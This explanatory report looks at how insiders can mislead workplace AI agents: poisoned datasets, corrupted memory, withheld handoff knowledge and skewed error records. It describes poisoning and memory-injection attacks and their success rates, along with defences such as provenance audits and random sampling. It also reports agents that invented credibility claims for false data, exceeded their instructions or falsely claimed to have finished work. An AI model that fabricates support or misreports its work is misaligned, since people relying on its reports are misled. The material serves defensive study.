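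Some agents made the false data look more credible. One stated that a corrupted dataset was pre-registered, meaning its creators had publicly committed to a research plan in advance, although the documentation contained no such claim. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper had cited the corrupted dataset, when the paper had cited the original. When agents found both versions, they sometimes questioned the genuine one, repeating criticisms from the false documentation. An agent with a second source may therefore still trust the wrong one.

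The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the runs. A researcher also labelled a random tenth of them and agreed closely with the model (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.802). Scoring errors could move the percentages somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 49.56% to 6.0%.

### The provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues ran another 450 trials to test two defences. The first was a "scientist persona", extra instructions describing an intellectually honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The second kept the persona and added an audit of each dataset's provenance. The agent looked for credible papers that used the dataset, examined signs of reputation such as downloads, searched for statistical anomalies, compared the data with related datasets, and considered whether someone might have manipulated it on purpose. It then combined the results of these five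 checks into a risk score.

Each condition had 150 runs. With the persona alone, full success still occurred in 16.67% of runs. With the audit, it fell to zero, and the agents flagged poisoning in 77.33% of runs. The table gives the other results.

| Share of runs | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the corrupted data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False findings got through, with or without a caveat | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
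| Agent flagged poisoning | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

The adversary had no full successes in 150 runs against agents with the audit, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The agents still used the corrupted data in 60 runs, and in 13 its effects reached their findings, though with a caveat or partial detection. The experiment also did not test an adaptive adversary, who might prepare a dataset to pass the five checks.

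Still, the audit is a large improvement for something that requires only written instructions. The persona made agents more suspicious, but mostly after they had analysed the data, whereas the audit often stopped them from using it at all.

Comparison with related datasets was the check most strongly associated with a high risk rating, followed by the search for anomalies. References in papers and signs of reputation mattered less. The agents based the overall rating on the same five results, so this ranking only shows which checks they gave the most weight, and an agent could give weight to the wrong one.

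The audit also gave false warnings about genuine datasets in three cases, a false positive rate of 2.0%. All three had real statistical oddities. A company that adapted the audit would need to decide what happens after a warning, because stopping an agent's work over every odd record could delay more orders than a dishonest clerk would.

### From a remote stranger to an employee

An employee would have an easier job than the stranger in some respects. The stranger's attack depended on an agent searching the right site with the right words, whereas the warehouse agent has instructions to check the stock table every morning. The attack fully succeeded in about 59% of the runs in which agents retrieved the corrupted dataset, which is probably a better starting point for thinking about employees than the overall 49.56%. The employee may also know exactly what the agent will be asked to do, which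 the stranger did not.

Background knowledge would rarely help the company's agent either. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that their topics may have been easy to distort because there is no scientific consensus on them, and that agents might have firmer prior beliefs in medicine or the natural sciences. An agent has no prior belief about how many bearings are on shelf 12, so it has no reason to doubt the entry of 400 unless that number is unusual for the shelf.

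Other differences favour the company. Its agent does a narrower job, so someone can specify in advance which records it must compare. In the warehouse, the handheld scanners provide a count that the clerk did not type, and comparing it with the clerk's entry corresponds to the check that agents weighted most heavily in the audit. Papers and download counts are irrelevant to a stock table, but those checks mattered less. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* also recommends giving a system several sources of truth to check against each other.

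The comparison works only if the sources are independent. If the clerk who types the count can also edit the scanner log, a match between the two still depends on that clerk's honesty. A match is also not independent confirmation if the log takes its numbers from the stock table, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone. A company that wants to copy the audit should first find out where each of its records comes from.

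None of this shows how often malicious employees succeed. The experiment used large tables and open research questions, and its false data came with documentation containing arguments for a conclusion. A clerk's single false number is simpler, and one required comparison might catch it every time or never, depending on what the agent compares it with.

### When the false item stays in memory

An agent can keep using a false item from its memory after someone has corrected the original record. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how this can happen without a break-in, when a tool returns a corrupted input and the agent saves it as part of its regular operation. A coworker could therefore corrupt the memory by altering something the agent reads, without having access to the memory itself.

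*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses MINJA, a memory poisoning attack whose creators reported planting false entries more than 95% of the time and achieving the intended effect more than 70% of the time on most datasets. The paper criticises those tests for largely using idealised or controlled settings. It also relays the creators' explanation that filters failed because the planted text contained plausible reasoning and looked harmless in context. A sentence saying that a seal is obsolete would get past filters for the same reasons.

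Later benchmarks still found the problem in every system they tested. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories. With poisoned memories and no defence, 55% to 67% of their responses shifted towards the answer the attacker wanted. A company that evaluates an agent only with clean records would not detect this shift.

The defences in *MemPoison* helped only partly. A filter that looks for unusual memories left an overall corruption rate of 43.39%. Such a filter would be expected to miss a false item that looks ordinary, such as a routine stock note. Memory sanitisation, which tries to clean stored entries, did better, with an overall rate of 27.27%, and the agents still got 92.98% of clean tasks right. With sanitisation, the corruption rate ranged from 8.36% at the first of the benchmark's three levels to 36.99% at the third.

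The effect of poisoned information also depends on how an agent stores and retrieves its notes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) followed poisoned information through 155 tasks, each spread over several sessions, using five memory systems. All five were susceptible, but the later effects varied substantially. The paper focuses on malicious instructions that an agent reads in one session and acts on in another, so its results apply less directly to an inconspicuous false fact. They do suggest that a company can't assume another company's test applies to its own memory system.

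Correcting the shared page does not fully repair the damage at the warehouse. Someone must also find the summaries, budgets and memories that drew on the page, which is possible only if the agent recorded where each of them came from.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern of tampering with model training. Training takes place before anyone puts a model to work as an agent, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about the sabotage of agents. It helps mainly with questions of how to detect an insider and establish what that person did.

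ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that by October, posts on Chinese social media were alleging up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called the rumoured losses seriously exaggerated. It sued in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. It said the interference affected a research project but no official projects.

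The court awarded much less. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report based on the ruling, puts the award at 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, plus forfeiture of the intern's wages. Five days later, 凤凰网 reported that the court had also rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan tort claim (a tort is a civil wrong separate from any contract) and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

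In a podcast interview that month, the former intern admitted part of the conduct: using a program written with GPT to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days. The former intern said the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader had done nothing about it. The former intern denied interfering with anyone else's experiments and rejected the word "poisoning".

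虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) describes a statement in which five named former colleagues allege that the sabotage began in March 2024, three months earlier than ByteDance alleged, and affected two projects. They also allege that some of the changes left the training logs looking normal and made faults impossible to reproduce. The former intern's partial admission does not rule out this longer campaign, but the breach-of-contract ruling does not confirm it.

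According to the colleagues, the team discovered the altered code by chance on 30 July, while looking into a fault on one machine. Login records then showed that only one person other than the machine's owner had used it, and the next day the team found suspicious files in that person's directory. The colleagues say they had already spent months rerunning jobs and checking logs, but couldn't tell whether the faults came from hardware, data, settings or code. They also say that the intern attended some of the meetings about those faults, which would mean the team was discussing its suspicions with the person responsible.

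*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievance among the reasons an insider might maliciously modify a model, alongside ideology, espionage and sabotage for a foreign power. ByteDance's account and the former intern's both describe a grievance about colleagues or resources. Neither mentions fear of replacement by AI, so a company that looked only for employees hostile to AI could have missed the intern.

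新浪网's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports on another Chinese case, in which an algorithm engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system. It calls this Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The engineer also had to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan, less than half of ByteDance's award.

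## Withheld knowledge and poor handoffs

An investigator can check a false stock count against the shelf, and the entry records what somebody told the agent and when. A fact missing from a handoff note leaves no such entry. To prove that someone deliberately withheld the fact, an investigator has to establish that the person knew it when writing the note, realised that the agent needed it, didn't pass it on some other way, and left it out on purpose. A phone record might show that a supplier rang the clerk on Tuesday, but not what the clerk still remembered when writing the note on Friday.

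Every note leaves out nearly everything its writer knows, because including it all would make the note unreadable. An omission is therefore a defect only relative to a standard for what the note should contain.

### What the agent needs to know

An agent that takes over from a person needs at least the goal, the current state of the work, the constraints, any exceptions to the usual rules, and whatever the person knows that isn't in any record. Suppose the warehouse clerk goes on leave and writes this note.

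| What the agent needs | What the clerk's note contains |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the assembly line supplied until the 30th |
| Current state | 40 bearings on the shelf; belts due on Thursday |
| Constraints | Reorder bearings when stock falls below 30; get approval for anything over £5,000 |
| Exceptions | Nothing |
| Unwritten knowledge | The belt supplier ignores orders that arrive after noon on Fridays |

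In fact, 25 of the 40 bearings come from a batch that failed inspection and is waiting to go back to the manufacturer. The clerk knows this and doesn't mention it. The line uses five bearings a day, so the agent orders nothing until the third day, when the count drops to 25. By then the fitters have used all 15 good bearings, and new ones take a week to arrive.

The agent compared the stock table with the scanner log, as required, before it decided to wait. Rejected bearings carry the same barcode as good ones, so the two records agreed, and both were correct. As with the late seals, the agent was not at fault.

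A fixed form would make such a gap easier to see. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested one for coding agents that take over each other's unfinished work. The form lists the files changed, the evidence from tests, remaining uncertainties, the risk of undoing a change, and what the successor should verify. Software fills in some fields from the logs, and the outgoing agent completes the rest. The successor is instructed to treat the note as historical evidence and check it against the files before relying on it.

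In the warehouse, a compulsory field for exceptions would also force the clerk to either mention the rejected batch or write "none", a false statement that an investigator could check. The investigator still wouldn't know whether the clerk had lied or forgotten. A form also prompts people only for the kinds of facts its designer thought of.

### What a poor handoff costs

Researchers have measured the harm from poor handoffs mainly in software, where hidden tests can check whether the finished work is correct. Nobody in these studies was trying to make an agent fail, and most of the handoffs were between AI agents, so the studies are only indirect evidence of what happens when a person withholds knowledge.

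KC and Budathoki interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks. Three successor models then resumed from each point, with either the files alone or the files plus a log or notes. With the extra information, the median successor took 20% to 59% fewer steps. Success rates rose by only 1.1 to 14.9 percentage points, and several of the smaller gains could be due to chance. An agent without notes may therefore still finish the job, but more slowly and at greater expense, and a manager who sees only the bill may think the agent is inefficient. The warehouse agent is worse off than these successors because searching the stock records would not reveal the rejected batch.

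Work that looks finished can mislead an agent. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents programming work that an earlier agent had submitted as complete, although it still failed hidden tests. The new agents received the original request and the files, with no warning. On tasks from one of the two source benchmarks, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started afresh. GPT-6-Sol had the highest success rate on the inherited work, at 33.5%, compared with 65.6% on the same tasks when it started afresh.

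The inherited work was usually close to correct, and the median example on that benchmark already passed 98.4% of the tests. The agents took the existing work as a guide to what remained to be done instead of checking it against the request, a mistake Li and colleagues call "acceptance bias". In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, though the agents could pass most of those tests when they started from scratch. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the changes, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without editing any files.

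*SWE-Residual* cites *AbsenceBench* (2025) as evidence that language models struggle to notice what is missing from an input. This weakness could also affect an agent when a person gives it a well-written handoff note that leaves out important information. The gap may be harder to find in a handoff note than in a programmer's request, because the note is often the only statement of what the agent should know. A request at least states what the finished work must do, so a careful agent can work out what is missing.

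Small omissions can also build up over a series of tasks. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs to fix in order, 304 bugs in all. The models fixed 58.9% of the bugs on average when the correct fixes for earlier bugs were already in place, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. Keeping the conversation history from earlier bugs raised the latter figure only to 36.9%.

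GPT-5.5 fixed 75.9% of third bugs when the earlier fixes were correct but only 28.2% when it had made those fixes itself, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves. In one set of runs, Jin and colleagues found that the same model could fix 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs (48%) from a correct starting point, and they attribute those 318 to the earlier work. Where they could trace one to a single file, the earlier fix had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. Some of the tests check for details that nobody could have inferred from the bug descriptions, so the models aren't to blame for every omission.

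These agents left out far more than they wrongly added, even though they had no grudge against their successors, who were usually themselves. If people behave similarly, a gap in a handoff is weak evidence that someone meant harm.

When the person with the missing knowledge is still available, the agent can ask, but working through someone else also makes tasks harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents that diagnosed faulty phones. In one condition, the agent controlled everything, including the customer's phone. In the other, a simulated customer held the phone, and the agent had to explain what to check and which settings to change. The success rate was about 20 percentage points lower when the customer held the phone.

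The simulated customer was meant to cooperate but made critical errors about 6% of the time, which may explain part of the drop. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may show a smaller drop. Still, the drop occurs even when everyone is trying to help, and a colleague who answers an agent's questions slowly or vaguely can add to it.

### Documents with the substance removed

Employers have good reason to want their employees' knowledge in a form that AI can use. Ekelhart and colleagues describe a company that gave more than 5,000 customer-support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of their most successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices and less skilled workers.

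Some Chinese companies have asked staff to turn their experience and intuition into prompts and workflows, so that the work can continue after they leave. This is called "skill distillation". Caixin Global (2026) divides it into four steps: collecting data such as messages and mouse movements, cleaning it, training a model, and deploying the model while people move into oversight. In spring 2026, an open-source project called colleague.skill went viral by offering to do something similar to individual workers, using their digital traces to imitate how they work.

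A counter-tool, anti-distillation.skill, appeared within a week, according to an AI-generated summary of a later cover story by Caixin Global (2026). It rewrites the documents that an employee has to submit for AI training, replacing the main insights with "correct but useless nonsense", while the employee keeps the originals privately. The company receives documents that look complete but are no use to an agent.

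The tool attracted more than 4 million views. Views measure interest, and someone who enjoys a joke at an employer's expense may never run the software. Caixin's summary doesn't include the number of users or identify any company that received a rewritten document or any agent that performed worse. Interest also spread abroad. A Hoover Institution reading list includes Caiwei Chen's report for MIT Technology Review of 20 April 2026, *Chinese tech workers are starting to train their AI doubles—and pushing back*, but press coverage isn't evidence of use either. The safest conclusion is that many people liked the idea and an unknown number, possibly very few, acted on it.

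A disappointing agent wouldn't prove that someone had used the tool. The World of Chinese cites developers who built AI simulators of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known college-admissions adviser, and estimated the resemblance at only 50% to 60%, though presumably nobody had stripped the substance from their material. An agent trained on a colleague's honest documents could turn out just as badly, particularly if the colleague's skill depends on judgements that are hard to write down.

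People also disagree about whether employees owe their employers this knowledge. Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, told The World of Chinese that tacit knowledge developed at work should in principle belong to the workers. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, reflects a similar view by helping employees hand over standard procedures while keeping the skills that are hardest to replace. If Chen is right, an employee may be entitled to withhold those skills. That wouldn't justify passing off a hollow document as the real one, because the employer would then build an agent on it without knowing what was missing.

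### Meta's recordings

An employer that records people at work depends less on what they choose to write down. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes the Model Capability Initiative, under which Meta began installing software on US employees' computers in April 2026. The software captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, and Meta uses the data to train agents to use computers more like people do. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that they couldn't opt out on a work laptop. Meta said it wouldn't use the recordings in performance reviews. That same week, it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

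Employees objected in internal discussions, asking how Meta would avoid capturing their health or financial information, what safeguards would prevent misuse, and whether the project had gone through a privacy review. Caixin reported that some called the project an "employee data extraction factory". Neither Platformer nor Caixin reports that anyone spoiled the recordings or that an agent learned less as a result.

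Recordings would still leave some gaps in a handoff. If the warehouse clerk had heard about the rejected batch from an inspector on the warehouse floor, a complete record of the clerk's keystrokes would include the count of 40 but not the rejected batch.

### Experiments on withholding

In psychology and management research, "knowledge hiding" means deliberately concealing something another person has asked for. Li, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *From Synergy to Strain*, surveyed 348 employees of Chinese technology, finance and manufacturing firms three times during June 2025. People who worked more closely with AI tended to feel less secure in their jobs, and those who felt less secure reported more knowledge hiding.

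Working with AI had an indirect effect on knowledge hiding, through job insecurity, of only 0.06 on five-point scales. Oddly, the separate estimates for people with low and high trust in AI were 0.28 and 0.13, both larger than the overall figure. The researchers recruited firms through their own contacts, and participants reported on their own behaviour. The survey measured knowledge hiding in general, so someone with a high score might have hidden knowledge from colleagues but not from the AI.

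Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied sharing with AI more directly in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*. They gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a discount or rating an employee's performance, and software extracted reusable knowledge from their answers. The participants then decided whether to let others reuse it. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant either human professionals or AI systems as the recipients. Thirty of the 31 people in the human group agreed to share, as did 23 of the 30 in the AI group.

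The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size is very uncertain with so few people. Three-quarters of the AI group still agreed, although participants in a paid study may be more obliging than employees who fear for their jobs. Those who declined did so openly, so a real employer would have known that something was missing. People who explained what they wanted to withhold most often mentioned conversations, usually because these contained private matters or would be misleading out of context. A colleague may leave something out of a handoff for the same reasons.

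People may also become more guarded once they learn what their employer can do with records of their work. In *Labor as Capital*, a preliminary working paper, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 employed Americans one of two short videos about AI in the workplace. Both described tasks that AI can perform, but only one explained that AI can learn them from data on how employees work. Viewers of that version scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share knowledge, such as by documenting their work or giving a recorded demonstration. They were also 19% more likely to expect to slow down or avoid monitored systems if their employer were watching, but this difference was not statistically significant.

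These answers concern intentions, but Cullen and colleagues also made a real request. They asked each person for permission to use their answers from that survey to develop an AI that takes surveys. Many participants earn money from surveys, so they had some reason to refuse. Most people in both groups agreed, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3%, a marginally significant result. Saying that you would refuse your employer is easier than refusing a researcher who asks for answers you have already given, so neither result settles what people would do at work.

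The paper also contains an economic model of workers who train their own replacements. In the first of two periods, workers decide how much knowledge to contribute, and the firm uses their contributions, k₁, to train an AI system of quality α(k₁). In the second period, the firm and the workers bargain over wages again, but the firm can now produce α(k₁) even if it leaves a job unfilled. Suppose a worker produces 100 and the two sides evenly split whatever the worker adds. Without AI, the worker gets 50. If the AI can produce 60 on its own, the worker adds only 40 and gets 20.

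The firm can't solve this by paying for knowledge directly, because it can't observe how much each worker knows. It also can't commit in advance to second-period wages. Withholding some knowledge in the first period therefore protects the worker's later pay, even if the worker has nothing against the AI. But the withholding immediately reduces output and makes the AI worse, and under some conditions it leaves the firm worse off than if the technology had never existed.

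Cullen and colleagues use the model to compare remedies. If each worker can sell their own data, nobody has a reason to withhold it, and 70% of the workers they asked favoured this option. But one worker's data can partly substitute for another's, so each sale weakens everyone else's bargaining position. If workers instead own the data collectively and bargain as a group, the model predicts that both they and the firm will be better off than without AI. The model assumes that the group has no internal disagreements, which is optimistic.

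Credit might be a simpler incentive. In Song and colleagues' experiment, people in the AI group expected that credit would make them considerably more willing to share. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) is a registered field experiment that tests this at a large consulting firm. The firm is inviting about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge, and half of the teams can earn recognition, promotion opportunities and intellectual property they can keep if they leave. The main outcome is whether employees sign up. The researchers also plan to examine how much time and data employees put into training, since someone can sign up and then teach the agent very little. The trial runs until July 2027 and has no published results yet.

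## Selective error reporting and misplaced blame

Selective reporting can get a good agent withdrawn even if nobody falsifies a count or withholds a fact. It can also be unintentional.

### How uneven reporting distorts the record

Suppose that over three months an agent causes A failures at the warehouse and people cause H. Staff report each of the agent's failures with probability a and each human failure with probability h. The record will then contain about aA agent failures and hH human ones, so the agent's apparent share of the failures is

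aA / (aA + hH)

If the agent causes 40 failures and staff cause 60, and staff report 90% of the agent's failures but only 30% of their own, the record will include 36 agent failures and 18 staff failures. The agent will appear to cause 67% of failures, although it causes 40%.

The size of the distortion depends only on the ratio of a to h. The true ratio of agent failures to human failures is 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Staff are three times as likely to report an agent failure as a human one, so the recorded ratio is three times as high, at 2. If they reported 10% of both kinds, the record would be very incomplete but would still give roughly the right share. Urging staff to report more of the agent's errors can therefore make the record more misleading even as it becomes more complete.

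The 54 entries can give a skewed picture even if they are all true and nobody meant any harm. A clerk who puts a delivery on the wrong shelf can move it without leaving a record. When the agent orders from the wrong supplier, the clerk has to ask someone to cancel the order, which creates a record. An employer might also ask for reports of AI errors during a trial but not human ones.

Uneven reporting can also favour the agent. When a colleague corrects its orders without reporting the errors, fewer of its errors are recorded and it looks better than it is.

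A change in reporting can also look like a change in performance. If staff report 45% of the agent's failures in spring and 90% in summer, its recorded failures will double even if it works as before. A clerk who starts a campaign against the agent in June could cause this, but so could a memo asking everyone to be more vigilant.

People are poor at estimating from memory how often agents fail. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect, such as exceeding its instructions or falsely claiming to have finished. They also questioned 73 experienced users. Neither the posts nor the users' unprompted memories gave reliable estimates of how common each failure was, and users remembered more when shown specific scenarios. The users also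 thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. If this impression is correct, an error record may omit many of the failures that matter most.

Even a complete record of failures can mislead if it ignores how much work each party does. If the agent handles 2,000 orders and people handle 1,000, then 40 agent failures are 2% of its orders and 60 human failures are 6% of theirs. A fair comparison must also account for whether people get the harder orders.

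### Auditing a random sample

The best remedy is to check a random sample of tasks, whether or not anyone has reported a problem with them. Suppose a larger warehouse handles 3,000 orders a month. Its error record for March lists 80 failures, with 50 of them, or 63%, attributed to the agent. An auditor picks 300 orders at random, checks each from start to finish and finds 15 failures. The sample is a tenth of all orders, so the warehouse probably had about 150 failures, nearly twice the number recorded.

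The auditor attributes six of the 15 failures to the agent and nine to people, which suggests that the agent caused 40% of them. Deciding who caused each one takes a separate analysis. The auditor can also compare the sample with the error record. If the record already contains five of the six agent failures but only three of the nine human ones, a is roughly 0.83 and h is roughly 0.33.

These estimates are imprecise because of sampling error. The true number of failures could plausibly be from about 85 to 245, and the agent's share from 16% to 68%. The second range includes the record's 63%, so the auditor should combine several months of samples before accusing anyone of selective reporting.

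The auditor must draw the sample from a complete list of orders, one that nobody with a stake in the result can edit, and staff shouldn't know in advance which orders will be checked. A small random sample will miss most rare, expensive failures, so the auditor could check half of the orders above £5,000 and one in 20 of the rest, then count each failure in the first group as two and each in the second as 20.

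If an audit isn't possible, for instance because the goods are gone, an investigator can try capture–recapture estimation. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what proportion of a second catch is marked. If two lists of failures have lengths n₁ and n₂, and m failures are on both, the estimated total number of failures is n₁n₂/m.

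Suppose the assembly line has a list of 45 complaints about March, and 30 of them also appear among the 80 failures in the error record. The formula gives 80 × 45 / 30 = 120, which is too low if the true number is 150. The method assumes the lists are independent, meaning a failure's presence on one doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. But a failure that stops the line is likely to be on both lists, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too small.

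The error can go the other way if the clerk doesn't bother to record failures that the line has already complained about. If the clerk hides some failures that the line never notices, they appear on neither list, and the overlap can't reveal them.

Random selection makes the audit independent of the error record because chance alone decides which orders the auditor checks. Eight of the 15 failures in the audit were already among the 80 in the error record, so the estimated total is again 80 × 15 / 8 = 150.

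### Crash statistics for driverless cars

Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers have already had to deal with uneven reporting. In the US, companies report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, including very minor ones, but human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. In the formula, a is therefore much higher than h, although nobody is trying to make the cars look bad.

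Figures from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, indicate how many minor crashes this adds. In 45% of its reported crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Such crashes usually cause only a dent or a scratch. Waymo says it can't yet compare with much confidence how often its cars and human drivers have them.

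Raw totals are therefore a poor basis for comparison. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the US. But according to the paper, the first figure includes near misses and software anomalies that human drivers wouldn't report to the police. It also counts incidents from several jurisdictions but only miles driven in California.

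Counting only crashes that are hard to hide can reduce the bias. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's finding that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo puts the difference at 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three when human drivers would have had about 50. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. But serious crashes are rare, so a company whose cars have driven far less could learn little from them.

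Researchers can also adjust the human figures for unreported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison that did so over 7.1 million Waymo miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than for human drivers, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The accuracy of such an adjustment depends on the estimate of what went unreported. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that driverless cars and people have, avoids relying on a single assumption by bracketing which crashes count as police-reportable on both sides.

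The driver at fault doesn't control the record of insurance claims, since the owner of a damaged car has a reason to file a claim even if that driver would prefer they didn't. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, also described in the pricing paper, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four markets. That overall figure hides the result in Austin, one of the four, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

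A warehouse could use the same methods. Stoppages on the assembly line are hard to hide, and the fitters' complaints don't depend on the clerk. The warehouse should also distinguish between involvement and fault. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver ran into a stationary Waymo car. Similarly, an agent that orders too little because of a clerk's false count is involved in the failure, whether or not it was at fault.

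### Responsibility for an "AI employee"

The label an employer gives an AI agent may affect how carefully people check its work and whom they hold responsible for its errors. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the consulting firm BCG in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their employer listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

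About a week later, the managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with errors built in. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, a human employee called Alex or an AI employee called ALEX-3. Of the 857 participants, the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

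Across all 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation chart. The table shows the results for that subgroup.

| Outcome | Average with "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of the review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7 points |
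| Asked for another review when doing so could cost money | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

Overall accuracy is an F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flagged items that were errors. Its fall of 0.07 is a decline of about 16%. The evidence for the shift in responsibility is weaker than for the other changes. Wiles and colleagues found that the label's effect on responsibility differed between this subgroup and other managers only at the 10% significance level.

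The subgroup was also small. If 23% of the 813 belonged to it, it had fewer than 200 people, divided among three labels. The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the organisation charts, and companies with agents on their charts differ from others. Company size, industry and managers' use of AI did not reproduce the pattern, but some other difference between the companies might.

The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, which might have made its work seem more trustworthy. However, the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in the subgroup reviewed Alex's drafts no less accurately than the tool's.

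Some public accounts have made the result sound more general than it was. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, BCG's summary of a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), reports 18% fewer errors found without mentioning the subgroup. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also omits that there was no effect on average. *Adding AI to the Org Chart* (Krass) reports the result correctly.

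Matthew Kropp of BCG told Rogelberg that the extra requests for review amounted to "passing the buck", but the experiment's payments suggest a kinder interpretation. Managers gained money by asking for another review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost money by asking if they had caught most of them. In the subgroup, managers who saw the "AI employee" label reviewed the documents less well, but they chose the option that paid more more often and were more likely to ask for help when they needed it.

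The experiment also suggests that random audits can miss many errors. Managers who thought the drafts came from an AI tool caught only about 41% of the errors. If the warehouse auditor caught the same share, the 15 failures found in the sample would imply about 37 real ones, and about 370 for the month. Comparing an order with a shelf is probably easier than proofreading a budget under time pressure, but the warehouse could measure how many errors the auditor catches by planting a few known ones in the sample. It should also hide from the auditor whether a person or the agent did each task, in case knowing this affects how carefully the auditor checks.

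### When blame falls on the machine or the person

One manager told Wiles's team about an agent called Kevin. According to Krass, when something went wrong, people would ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found a similar tendency in a 2006 experiment that varied a robot's autonomy and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and gave themselves and other participants less. When it explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot less.

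Blame can also fall on a person who had only limited control over a complex system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. Here, the person takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where much of the blame fell on the operators. Case histories like these show that this happens, but not how often.

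Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame when a human and a machine share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. If only one erred, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both erred, people blamed the machine less. The missing bearings fit the second case, because the clerk entered a false count and the agent skipped a required check. In the loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, where nobody knew who had erred, people likewise assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI.

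These results may differ because of who was judging. Kim and Hinds, like Wiles and colleagues, asked people about work they had taken part in, so participants could make themselves look better by blaming the machine. Awad's and Nyilasy's participants read about strangers and had nothing to gain. The experiments also used different tasks and machines, and none of them tested this explanation directly.

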